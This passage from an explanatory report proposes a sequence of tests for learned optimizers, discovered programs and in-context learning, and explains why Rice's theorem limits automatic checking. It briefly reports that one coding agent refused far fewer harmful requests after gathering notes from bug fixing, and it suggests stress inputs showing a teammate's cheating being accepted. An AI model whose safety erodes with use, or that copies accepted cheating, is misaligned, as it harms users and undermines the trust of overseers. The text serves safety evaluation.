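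It matters whether a test certifies a learning rule or only a model trained with it. Wu and colleagues continued training an image classifier with a lower learning rate and confirmed a gain of 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images. The check took about half a minute, but it certified only one model. To certify the new learning rate, they would have had to compare many pairs of training runs. At the speed of their experiment, 300 pairs would take about ten days on the same GPU.

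### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing is needed partly because no automatic checker can correctly approve or reject every rule from its code when rules are written in a general-purpose programming language. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which covers every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. For each property the theorem covers, any checker must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs.

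No checker can determine, for every possible learning rule, whether the rule will ever change the model. Someone could write a rule that runs an arbitrary program and then takes one step of SGD. This rule changes the model only if the program finishes, so a checker that worked on every rule could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

People can still prove things about a particular rule despite the theorem, such as the limit on Lion's step. They can also use a cautious checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and can refuse to use any rule that gets that result.

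Such a checker is more useful when rules are written in a restricted language. Programs in Lion's search have no loops, so every update finishes. A checker can often bound the size of an update by tracking the range of possible values through each operation. If the last two operations are a tanh and a multiplication by 0.01, no entry of the update can exceed 0.01 in magnitude. The same method works for a small fixed network like Celo2's. But these bounds apply only to a single update and don't answer most questions about a whole training run.

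### A sequence of tests

The following sequence is a proposal. Researchers have published evidence for many of the individual tests, but nobody seems to have evaluated the whole sequence.

| Step | Learned optimizer | Program | In-context learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | New models and datasets | The same, hidden until the search ends | New kinds of task, at several checkpoints | Published for all three |
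| Stress tasks | Extreme gradients, partly trained models | The same, plus unusual run lengths and changes in how the code is called | Rescaled inputs, false feedback, examples of cheating | Published examples of failures; a standard set with pass marks is a proposal |
| Growing scale | Larger models and longer runs | The same | Longer inputs, saved notes, more agents | Published scaling tests; the stop conditions are a proposal |
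| Checks on the trained model | Robustness, fine-tuning, compression and safety | The same | Safety tests before and after long use | Mostly published for hand-designed rules and in-context learning; largely a proposal for the others |

DiscoBench already keeps held-out tasks hidden from the agents that write programs. Before testing, testers should decide how many tasks to use and what counts as failure. They should then report the upper bound on the failure rate along with the average score. They should also repeat tests of in-context learning as training continues, since the ability can disappear.

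**Stress tasks** should come from known failures. One test for a learned optimizer is to continue training a model that Adam has partly trained, which made VeLO's loss spike. Testers should run a discovered program far past the length used in the search, and also stop it early, since one discovered game-playing rule has no average strategy to use before round 500. For in-context learning, they can multiply the inputs by 3 or add an example to the context in which a teammate cheats and the result is accepted. Because stress tasks are not drawn at random, passing them does not give a failure rate.

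A developer could test a rule at increasing scale by using it to train models with 10 million, 100 million and then 1 billion parameters, with an Adam run at each size for comparison. If the data grow in proportion to the model, each stage takes about 100 times the compute of the one before, so the two smaller stages add only about 1% to the compute used by the largest. The developer would stop if the rule's lead over Adam shrank at two stages in a row, or if activations grew beyond the range seen at the previous size. A rising loss is a poor reason to stop VeLO, because its loss can rise before dropping late in training. The developer would need saved checkpoints, because switching back to Adam doesn't undo earlier updates. For in-context learning, the developer would lengthen the input and add saved notes in stages, and clear both if safety scores fell.

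The best comparison for a model trained with a new rule is a model that Adam trained to the same loss on the same data. Testers should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning and after compression, since compression has brought back text that models seemed to have forgotten. For in-context learning, they should also test the model after it has worked for a while, because one coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes from ordinary bug fixing. A good result applies only to the model tested, so developers need to repeat these checks for every important model that the rule trains.
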